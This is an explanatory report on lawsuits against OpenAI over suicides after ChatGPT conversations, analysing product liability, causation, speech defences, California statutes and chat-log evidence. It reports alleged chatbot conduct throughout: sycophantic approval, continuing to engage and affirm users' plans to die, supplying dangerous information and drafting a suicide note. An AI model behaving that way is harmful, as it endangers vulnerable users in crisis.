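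OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The traditional legal definition supports the company. Berbari and Laws quote an influential summary of American law that defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, changes from month to month and gives each user a different answer. On this view, it is closer to a service such as tutoring than to a physical good, so people who sue over it would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

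OpenAI can also cite *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023). Angela Underwood Jacobs sued Meta over the killing of her brother, a federal security officer, by men who had allegedly met through Facebook. A California trial judge dismissed her negligent design claim, ruling that Facebook, as a platform "that connects its users", was more like a service than a product. That reasoning fits ChatGPT poorly, because Amaurie Lacey was talking to OpenAI's software itself rather than to someone he had met through it.

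Later in 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took a different approach in the federal social media cases. She declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product and instead examined separately each function the plaintiffs had challenged. A weak parental control, for instance, resembles a medicine bottle cap that a child can open, even if that comparison doesn't fit the rest of the app.

The families would do well on some features under Gonzalez Rogers's approach. OpenAI could change Memory, age prediction and alerts to parents without altering what any particular reply says. Flattery and warmth are harder to separate from the words. If Schulman follows her approach, Amaurie's father might keep his claim about Memory and lose part of his claim about ChatGPT's affectionate manner.

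Some of the families' supporters overstate how much courts have decided. *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an article for plaintiffs' lawyers in Advocate Magazine, claims that courts in Florida and California have recognised language model platforms as products. But the California ruling it cites, by Gonzalez Rogers, concerned social media, and the Florida ruling, by Judge Conway in the Garcia case, applied only to claims about defects in the app. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) more cautiously describe a change of mindset that is forcing courts to consider such claims.

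Kuhl's 2023 ruling in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* is the most awkward one for the families. She dismissed the strict product liability claims against the social media companies but allowed the negligence claim to proceed. K.G.M. therefore won without a court accepting that Instagram was a product. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* overstates the importance of the product question by calling it "dispositive". If OpenAI wins on this point, the families lose their strict liability claims but can still win by proving negligence.

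Schulman doesn't have to follow Kuhl or any other trial judge. He could also postpone the question. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative ruling from San Diego, McLaughlin (2023) let plaintiffs suing Uber proceed because they had alleged that its app was a product, and left proof for later. The advantage of deciding after discovery is that the judge would know how ChatGPT's features work.

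### Two tests for a defective design

Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families must still show that its design was defective. California has two tests, which its supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff has to satisfy only one.

Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors can apply the test without expert testimony in cases such as a parked car that explodes.

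Under the *risk-benefit test*, the plaintiff first shows that the design caused the harm. The company must then prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, and this burden of proof gives plaintiffs a considerable advantage. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

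The two tests can produce different results for the same feature. One example is a chatbot continuing to talk after a user states a plan to die, as ChatGPT did for hours with Zane Shamblin.

**What a consumer would expect.** The Raines argue, in Advocate Magazine's summary, that nobody expects an AI to build intimacy with a child or give him information about suicide. OpenAI's best answer is *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a car-collision case that limited the consumer-expectations test to dangers people can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that nobody has everyday experience of how a language model should behave hours into a conversation, so jurors need expert testimony and should weigh risks and benefits instead.

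The families can reply that jurors don't need to understand how a model works to judge what it wrote to a person about to die. That seems right for ChatGPT's farewell to Shamblin, but less convincing for its simply continuing to talk, because many people would expect a chatbot to stay with someone in distress.

The consumer-expectations test can also become harder for plaintiffs to meet as people read about a product's failures, because they then expect less of it. After two years of news about these lawsuits, an ordinary user in 2027 may expect a chatbot to behave badly in a crisis, which would help OpenAI in cases over later deaths.

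**Risks and benefits.** The harm is death, and conversations with suicidal users aren't rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026 would be about 1.35 million people a week. The dispute would then mostly be about which safer designs were available and how they would affect other users.

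| Change once a user states a plan to die | Possible benefit | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | Stops any encouragement or dangerous answers | Leaves a person alone in a crisis |
| Keep talking but refuse dangerous information from then on | Keeps the person company without helping them die | Blocks some questions from writers, nurses and students |
| Repeatedly urge contact with a crisis line or relative | Costs little and may prompt a call | May become easy to ignore |
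| Alert a reviewer or a chosen contact | Brings in a human | Less privacy, and some false alarms |

A filter that wrongly stopped one user in a thousand each week would interrupt about 900,000 people. Most would lose only an evening's work on a novel or an essay, but some would be people in distress, with no plan to die, who had finally felt able to talk about how they felt.

The second change in the table is the hardest for OpenAI to argue against. Its own published rules already barred ChatGPT from enabling self-harm, so the company could hardly call such a refusal undesirable. It would have to say that it didn't know how to make GPT-4o refuse reliably over a long conversation. Better results from later models would suggest that reliable refusal was possible by late 2025, though not necessarily in the spring, when Adam Raine died.

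Advocate Magazine cites a therapy chatbot called Therabot as another safer design. Researchers at Dartmouth tested it in a clinical trial of 106 adults and reported an average 51% reduction in symptoms among those with depression. The result suggests that a chatbot can discuss mental illness helpfully. But the researchers built Therabot for that purpose and still concluded that it needed clinicians' oversight, so a jury could learn little from it about what OpenAI could have done with a general assistant at reasonable cost.

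A broader objection is that the concept of a design defect doesn't suit a language model at all. The National Law Review article on the coordination order quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describing modern AI as "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". No one at OpenAI wrote the reply that approved of Shamblin's silence towards his parents, whereas a programmer writes the code that makes a video game character speak. The argument is that if engineers can't say why a model produced certain words, a jury can't identify the flaw responsible.

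This argument is weaker than it appears, because courts hold drug makers responsible for a medicine's effects even when the makers don't know exactly how it works. The families can also criticise decisions that people made, such as which ratings to use in training, whether to act on a filter's score and when to release the model, without explaining its inner workings. After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update in April 2025, it named several changes in training that might together have caused the problem. It could do this without knowing why the model chose any particular word.

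Advocate Magazine also mentions a *manufacturing defect*, which means that one copy of a product departs from its maker's design. ChatGPT's last goodbye to Shamblin might count as a faulty copy, because shortly before, it had answered much the same message with a crisis line number. None of the first seven suits includes this claim, and it would raise the question of what counts as a "copy" when software writes a new text each time. But a family making the claim would not have to debate feasible alternatives, because OpenAI's published rules would serve as the intended design.

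The failure-to-warn claims need evidence about particular risks. When Judge Seeborg let the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death continue, he noted that such a claim depends on what the defendant knew. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he thought the risk to other people might differ from the risk of self-harm. A document about delusions might therefore help Michael Lines more than it helps Amaurie's father.

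### Suicide and the chain of causation

Courts used to treat suicide as the dead person's own deliberate act, which relieved earlier wrongdoers of responsibility for the death. California still follows a version of this rule. The leading case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow and her children sued people whose threats and accusations had allegedly driven her husband to kill himself.

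The appeals court distinguished between intentional and negligent wrongdoing. Someone who sets out to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if that distress was a substantial factor in it. Negligence leads to liability only if it caused a mental illness that gave the person who died an uncontrollable impulse to end their life. If that person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, the law does not treat the negligence as the cause of the death.

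This rule is a serious problem for the ChatGPT cases. Few of the families' allegations suggest that OpenAI wanted to distress anyone, so under *Tate* they will probably need to prove an uncontrollable impulse. The chat logs may weaken that argument. OpenAI can present Shamblin's long last conversation, in which he considered reasons to live, as evidence that he remained in control.

The families reply that *Tate* concerned negligence and intentional harm, not defective products, and that a company shouldn't escape strict liability because the victim of its product was desperate. They also argue that the suicides were foreseeable. A later act normally breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant had no particular reason to guard against it. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unattended, for example, can't blame the patient for doing what it was supposed to prevent. The families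 say OpenAI knew of the risk because it had written rules for conversations about suicide.

OpenAI can answer that a hospital has custody of its patients and a chatbot does not. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who counselled him. California's supreme court held that the pastors, who were not therapists and had no custody of him, had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI can argue that there is even less reason to impose this duty on a software company than on untrained counsellors who met him face to face. It made a related argument about third parties in the Florida State University case. According to Law360, it denied having a duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

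*Nally* strongly supports OpenAI against a claim that ChatGPT merely failed to save someone, but less so against a claim that ChatGPT made things worse. A bystander may have no duty to talk someone out of suicide, but that doesn't entitle him to encourage it. On this point, the Lacey and Raine allegations about dangerous information are stronger than a claim that OpenAI should have called a parent.

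A family that gets past these rules must prove causation to a jury. In California, that means showing that the wrongdoing was a *substantial factor* in the death. The state's supreme court adopted this test for negligence in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), which Ayanian cites. The factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so depression and a chatbot's replies could both qualify. Jurors could reduce the damages by the dead person's own share of responsibility. If they valued a family's loss at $5 million and put that share at 60%, the family would receive $2 million.

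Ayanian also cites *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), which could require stronger proof of causation. A man sued doctors over his wife's death from cancer, and the court held that he couldn't recover for negligence that occurred when she already had less than an even chance of survival. By that logic, if experts agreed that a firm refusal by ChatGPT would have saved 40 out of 100 people in Amaurie's position, his father would lose, because Amaurie would probably have died anyway. The father's lawyers would answer that the doctors had failed to stop a disease, while ChatGPT allegedly supplied something that contributed directly to Amaurie's death. Nobody has a reliable figure for such a case, so each side's experts would have to argue from Amaurie's own circumstances.

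### Whether OpenAI "deliberately" aided a suicide

Four of the November 2025 suits also claim negligence per se based on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which prohibits deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. To prove this in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant broke a law, that the violation caused the harm, and that the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. The last requirement is easy to meet here, so the claim depends on whether OpenAI broke the law.

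The closest precedent is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), which involved the Ozzy Osbourne song that Barron's article about Sewell Setzer recalls. The parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's records cited the same statute. The appeals court rejected the argument because nothing suggested that Osbourne or his record company had intended to help this particular man die. Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier and never knew of him.

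ChatGPT's replies are more personal than a record. It answered one user, sometimes right after he said he wanted to die. A person who sent such messages could face prosecution. Michelle Carter, a Massachusetts teenager, was convicted of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

Software isn't a legal person, but the Penal Code treats a corporation as one, so the families have to show that OpenAI itself had the intention, even though no employee read the messages as they arrived. A filter might have given the messages a high score, which would be evidence that OpenAI's systems had detected a danger. But even a company that deliberately ignores such a score is being reckless about a death, not trying to cause it.

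The families could reply that OpenAI deliberately chose a design that it knew would sometimes encourage suicide. By that standard, a carmaker that knows some drivers will use its cars to kill themselves might also be aiding suicide, and a court is unlikely to accept that. The manslaughter claim in the Shamblin complaint avoids this problem because it requires only criminal negligence, not intent to kill.

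### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

If a stranger in a Facebook group encourages a teenager to harm himself, Meta can normally defend itself under Section 230 by saying that the stranger wrote the message. OpenAI cannot make that argument about the replies to Adam Raine, because its own model wrote them.

Section 230's protection remains strong where a third party really is involved. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store, though the plaintiffs could amend it. Section 230 barred the claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Other developers had made the apps, and Google had only offered them.

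AI companies' best argument for protection under Section 230 is that a model learns from text by millions of people, so its replies rearrange other people's information. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers this hard to sustain when a model writes new text instead of reproducing someone's work. The firm also notes that Altman seemed to distance AI companies from Section 230 at a Senate hearing in May 2023. That year, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument that AI output might fall outside Section 230. Neither remark binds a court, but OpenAI would have to explain Altman's.

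A chatbot may repeat details that the user has just supplied, and ChatGPT copied slang that Shamblin introduced. OpenAI could seek legal protection for repeating what users wrote, but not for the approval ChatGPT added.

Meta has a better version of the defence. After the K.G.M. verdict, it argued that the plaintiff had been addicted to other people's posts and videos, not to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. An endless feed has little appeal without content. If an appeals court accepts this argument, many social media verdicts could be overturned, but the ChatGPT cases might survive because a chatbot supplies both the platform and the content.

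Section 230 has also become less useful for avoiding a trial. On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the law is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. In Techdirt's *section 230*, Mike Masnick angrily objects that the law's whole value was to end weak cases early, before legal costs forced a company to settle. His point about costs is fair, particularly for small websites, but OpenAI can afford to defend itself. The ruling also doesn't bind the California state courts that are hearing most of the ChatGPT cases.

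### The free-speech defence

The families stress that ChatGPT itself wrote its replies, which weakens OpenAI's Section 230 defense but may strengthen its First Amendment defense. If the replies aren't somebody else's words, OpenAI can say that they are its own speech, or at least speech that its users have a right to receive.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* sets out the case for protecting chatbot output as speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and chatbot conversations are similarly interactive. Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution argues that emotional manipulation doesn't make chatbots special, since "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative". *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises the suicide of two teenagers, and he doesn't want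 juries deciding whether it was reasonable to write it that way.

A related worry is that fear of lawsuits would make speakers too cautious. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The Free Speech Center at MTSU's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the court's fear that liability "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". This danger also applies to chatbots, because a company that could be sued over any conversation about death might stop its model from discussing bereavement, euthanasia or the works of Camus.

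Parts of *Winter* could also help the families. The court contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be a product too.

The families' main reply is that ChatGPT, unlike Shakespeare, was writing to one boy who had told it about his suicide attempts. American law often imposes liability for words in that situation. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to stop taking a vital medicine can't defend a malpractice suit by calling the advice speech. A chatbot isn't a doctor, but the comparison shows that the law can treat a personal reply to someone in danger differently from a published work.

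The plaintiffs can also argue that they object to the design, not the words. Kuhl accepted that argument about Instagram in June 2026. She ruled that a 2024 Supreme Court decision protecting social media companies' choices about which posts to show did not apply, because it hadn't dealt with harm from the features themselves. Design and words are harder to separate in a chatbot, because a jury can hardly consider what happened to Adam Raine without reading what ChatGPT told him, whereas it can consider autoplay without watching any videos.

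In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court ruled in the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people to kill themselves. The court held that a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide violated the First Amendment but that a ban on assisting it did not, even when the assistance consisted of words. California courts needn't follow this decision, but if they did, the information the chatbot allegedly gave in the Lacey case would have less protection than the encouragement it allegedly gave in the Shamblin case.

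Judge Conway declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the Garcia settlement ended any chance of an appeal. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, contrasts her ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because of a First Amendment rule made for human publishers. The rule requires a public figure who sues over a false statement to show a certain degree of fault, which the host couldn't do.

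Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to end a defamation suit over false statements by its AI. A company can still lose if a chatbot's output is treated as the company's speech, since publishers are liable for some of what they publish.

### Two new California laws

California has passed two relevant laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. One of them, Assembly Bill 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault. The law also doesn't establish the intention that the families need to show under section 401(a).

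Senate Bill 243 regulates "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. They have further duties towards users they know to be minors, including reminding them to take breaks. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

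OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion. That argument would be hard to win, because the definition depends on what a system can do, and the exceptions mostly cover narrower tools such as customer service bots. A family could also use the law to claim negligence per se. It would be far more practical for that purpose than the Penal Code, because it doesn't require that anyone acted deliberately.

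Both laws will probably help some families more than others. Courts generally presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier conduct, and Adam Raine, Amaurie Lacey and Zane Shamblin all died in 2025. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his parents have the best chance of relying on both laws.

By early December 2026, the coordinated proceeding had produced no public ruling on product status, defect, causation, negligence per se, Section 230 or speech. Judge Murphy's order assigned review of Schulman's decisions to the First Appellate District in San Francisco. A published opinion from that court would be the first on these questions that California's trial judges had to follow, unless another appeals court ruled sooner.

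## What the chat logs can and cannot prove

If one of these cases reaches a jury, the chat log will probably be the main exhibit. A complete log is very good evidence of what the person and ChatGPT wrote to each other, but much weaker evidence of why the person died.

### How a family gets the log

Often a relative or friend finds the conversation on a device that is still logged in, as Amaurie Lacey's sister did on his phone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages. Most of it was about things like recipes and cover letters, but Sophie had also set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry and told it about suicidal thoughts that her human therapist didn't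 know she had. Her parents chose not to sue, so counts of lawsuits don't include her death.

Screenshots are the weakest copy of a chat. ChatGPT can also export an account's data as a file that contains every conversation still in the account, with the time of each message and usually the name of the model that wrote each reply. The file can also preserve versions of a conversation that the screen hides. When a user rewords a message or asks for a new reply, the screen shows only one version at a time, so a screenshot of a terrible reply might leave out a better one the user saw first.

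A family that can't get into the account has to ask OpenAI for the chat log. Suzanne Adams's estate says in its lawsuit that the company declined to give it the full history of her son's chats (Fortune, 2025). Once a family has sued, its lawyers can demand the log in discovery.

OpenAI may object that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, limits what online services can disclose of their users' messages. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the law didn't stop Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to the people handling his estate. But the commentary site veda.ng points out that the ruling didn't oblige Yahoo to hand them over. The law may not cover ChatGPT. On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applied to ChatGPT. Congress had in mind services that carry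 messages between people, whereas OpenAI's software is the other party to a ChatGPT conversation.

### Deleted conversations

A chat export leaves out conversations the user deleted, and OpenAI normally erases those within 30 days. If a teenager deletes a conversation on 1 March and dies on 20 March, the parents have until about the end of the month to make OpenAI keep it, and they may not yet know that their child used ChatGPT. A lawyer's letter warning of a lawsuit generally obliges a company to preserve relevant records, but it can't restore chats already erased.

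The preservation order in The New York Times's copyright case was unusually broad and may have saved some of Amaurie's deleted chats. Willison notes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it included supposedly temporary chats. VentureBeat reports that it exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and some business customers whose data OpenAI doesn't store, but those exemptions would rarely matter to these families.

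The judge issued the order on 13 May 2025. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, so by 11 May, two days before the order, OpenAI would normally have erased anything he had deleted. Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier died while the order was in force. Mathias Habib died seven months after it ended. Any chats he had deleted were probably gone before his parents sued, unless someone asked OpenAI to preserve his data soon after his death.

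### Getting the log into evidence

The side that offers a chat log in court has to show that it is genuine, which is usually easy. A relative can testify about finding it, and an expert can compare the exported log with the device and with OpenAI's own copy. Both sides rely on the logs in these cases, so neither has much reason to call them fake.

The parties are more likely to argue about whether a log is complete. For example, the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. Someone who read the log from only one account could badly misjudge what happened.

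California's hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they say is true, and it favours OpenAI. The state's Evidence Code lets the defendant in a wrongful death case use the dead person's statements against the family, so OpenAI can cite Adam's messages about his earlier suicidal thoughts. If his parents want to use his messages to prove that something happened, they need an exception to the rule, such as the one for statements about a person's feelings at the time. They can use ChatGPT's replies more easily, because they offer them to show what Adam read, not to prove that the replies are true.

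### Selective quotation and sealing

Both sides have used the logs selectively, SMVLC in its press release about Amaurie and OpenAI in its count of referrals in Adam's log. At trial, once one side quotes part of a conversation, California law lets the other introduce the rest of it on the same subject. Until then, people can check a quotation only if the log is public.

In the suits by the Tumbler Ridge victims and the government of British Columbia, OpenAI asked to keep the shooter's entire log secret. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate", partly because the media had already reported many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including advice about weapons, and ordered the release of the rest on 8 December. She refused the plaintiffs'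 request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor because ChatGPT's replies to a troubled user who said she was a minor are a central issue in the case.

Judge Schulman doesn't have to follow her. The chat log in a suicide case may also deserve more privacy, since it can contain a person's medical history and complaints about named relatives. Still, the ruling will make it harder for OpenAI to say that families quote selectively while it keeps the full logs under seal.

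### What OpenAI's records add

Even a perfect export doesn't identify the exact version of GPT-4o behind each reply, because OpenAI has repeatedly changed the model without changing its name. The company's records should show the version, the hidden instructions the model received, and any details that Memory added. Kristie Carrier especially needs the version history, because she blames updates in 2025 for the change in her daughter's conversations.

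If OpenAI kept the old version of the model, experts could also use those records to give it the same conversation 100 times and count the harmful replies. If 60 were harmful, the family could argue that the design made such a reply likely. If only one was, OpenAI could call it a rare failure. Repeating the test with a stricter instruction or filter would then show whether the safer design the family proposes would have worked.

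The log doesn't show safety flags either. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reports Carrier's allegation that ChatGPT did not flag Alice's repeated talk of suicide. She may be right, but only OpenAI can confirm it. OpenAI has said its filter sometimes "underestimates the severity" of what it scans, so a missing flag wouldn't mean the messages were harmless.

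A flag also doesn't prove that anyone read the message. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. The most valuable record for a family might be one showing when a reviewer opened a conversation and what they decided.

OpenAI has resisted handing over such material. In October 2026 it went to court in British Columbia to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

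### Four questions about a log

Arguments about these cases often run together four questions that need different evidence.

| Question | What a log can show | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person and ChatGPT write? | Almost everything, if it is complete | OpenAI's copy, to fill any gaps |
| Did the replies break OpenAI's own rules? | The replies | The rules in force that day, and expert judgement |
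| Did the replies change what the person did? | Timing, hesitation and stated plans | Witnesses, medical records and expert opinion |
| Do chatbots raise the suicide rate? | Almost nothing | Studies of very large groups |

Even with the full text, it can be hard to judge whether ChatGPT broke the rules. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, read Sophie Rottenberg's log for NPR. ChatGPT had told Sophie to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line, and someone checking replies one at a time might have passed many of them. Whiteside objected that ChatGPT answered Sophie's requests without responding to her state of mind, and never explored why she wouldn't tell her therapist. The log also contains a much clearer failure. ChatGPT at first refused to write a suicide note for Sophie, but later wrote the one she left for her parents.

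### Whether the replies changed what the person did

Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have shown more of her distress to her friends, parents or therapist, and "might be alive today". She could be right, but the log records only what Sophie told ChatGPT, so it can't prove what she would otherwise have told someone else.

A chat log is the strongest evidence of a chatbot's influence when a person states an intention, reads a reply and then does something different. Adam's message about leaving something out for his family to find is the best example so far. If other evidence shows that he meant to do it and dropped the idea after ChatGPT objected, a jury could reasonably conclude that the reply affected his decision. Messages in which ChatGPT merely agrees with a settled plan are weaker evidence of influence, however shocking they are.

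The main objection is that suicide has many causes and that experts understand them poorly. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes the case well. It cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the previous week or month. It also describes a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, none of whom had told him they meant to harm themselves. The argument is that if specialists can't foresee a patient's suicide, lawyers shouldn't be so sure that a chatbot caused one. Research on prediction supports this. Franklin and colleagues (2017) analysed 365 studies from five decades and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance.

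This is a good reason to distrust the claim that ChatGPT "killed" someone, but it doesn't defeat the lawsuits. The legal test of causation doesn't require a single cause. Predicting a death is also a different task from explaining it afterwards with a record of the person's last hours. Psychiatrists struggle to predict suicide partly because patients hide their intentions, but Shamblin and Adam stated theirs plainly to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's software had information that a doctor often lacks.

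A Techdirt reader suggested asking instead whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the death. That is roughly the test for negligence, though not for causation, and a chat log can help a great deal in answering it.

Other research bears on OpenAI's likely argument that a determined person would have died anyway. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, and found that after more than nine years, about 7% had died by suicide. Not all of them had wanted to die when they harmed themselves, but the result supports the families' reply that a delay can save a life.

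### What suicide notes leave out

Marquez-Garrett has said that suicide notes in AI cases rarely name a trigger. This implies that a chatbot can lead someone towards suicide without a break-up, a failed exam or any other event that would normally explain it.

The remark deserves some attention because Marquez-Garrett has read far more of these files than most people, but it has several problems as evidence. Most people who die by suicide leave no note, and many notes contain apologies and practical instructions instead of reasons. The firm's clients are also an unusual group, because parents with no explanation for their son's death are more likely to search his devices and call a lawyer than parents whose son wrote that he couldn't live without his girlfriend. Notes without a stated trigger would then be common in the firm's files even if chatbots had no effect.

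In some cases, ChatGPT may also have helped write the suicide note. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* reports the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT helped Adam with a first draft. Reiley said the note Sophie left didn't sound like her. Such a note is weak evidence of what the person was thinking. Shamblin's note, however, mentioned both his failure to look for a job and the time he spent with AI.

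Researchers could test the remark by comparing notes from people who used chatbots heavily with notes from similar people who didn't. The person reading the notes would not know which group each one came from.

### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the best-known figures, estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, the families' lawyers cited 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 100,000 of them would show such signs each week.

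OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT was receiving roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that would be more than a million such messages a day, too many for a small team to read. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap.

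The estimates depend heavily on how OpenAI's software classifies messages, and the company warned that they might "change materially". If 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag nearly 10,000. OpenAI can make the software stricter to avoid such mistakes, but it will then miss more people who are in danger.

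The figures also don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. A 2023 US government survey estimated that 12.8 million adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year and 3.7 million had made a plan. Many of them would use ChatGPT simply because so many Americans do.

### Studies of replies, harm and help

The best evidence on how chatbots reply to questions about suicide comes from tests in which researchers ask the questions themselves. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions related to suicide. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in total. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated highest in risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated lowest.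 The chatbots were much less consistent on the questions in between. ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time to questions rated one level below the highest risk. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they did not test the long conversations that matter most in the lawsuits.

Fortune's *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16* (2025) describes a harsher test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. The Center judged just over half of 1,200 replies harmful. It chose prompts meant to expose failures, so an ordinary teenager would see a lower share of harmful replies.

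More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five areas that October. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts for parents had not worked. That could matter to the Habibs because it suggests that linking their account to their son's might not have been enough.

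No published study has measured whether using a chatbot changes a person's risk of dying by suicide; the nearest research looks at mood. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms, but depressed people may turn to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, participants chose how much to use it, and every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT made them lonely.

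Some users say that chatbots help them. NPR cites a 2026 study led by McBain that found that as many as one in five American teenagers and young adults use chatbots or similar tools for their mental health. In an earlier McBain survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked AI for such advice, and 93% of those said it had helped. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were self-reports, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. But it would be strange to believe families who say a chatbot made things worse and dismiss every user who says the opposite. The Therabot trial also found a benefit, though that chatbot was built for therapy.

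### One death and the average

ChatGPT has so many users that many would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,500 of the 67.7 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 would die by suicide in a year, or more than 180 a week.

The current figure is probably higher. OpenAI's worldwide total grew from 700 million weekly users that August to 900 million in February 2026 and has risen since. If American use grew at the same pace, the US had about 87 million weekly users by that February. The national suicide rate fell slightly, to about 13.7 per 100,000, in 2024. At that rate, roughly 12,000 of those users would be expected to die by suicide each year.

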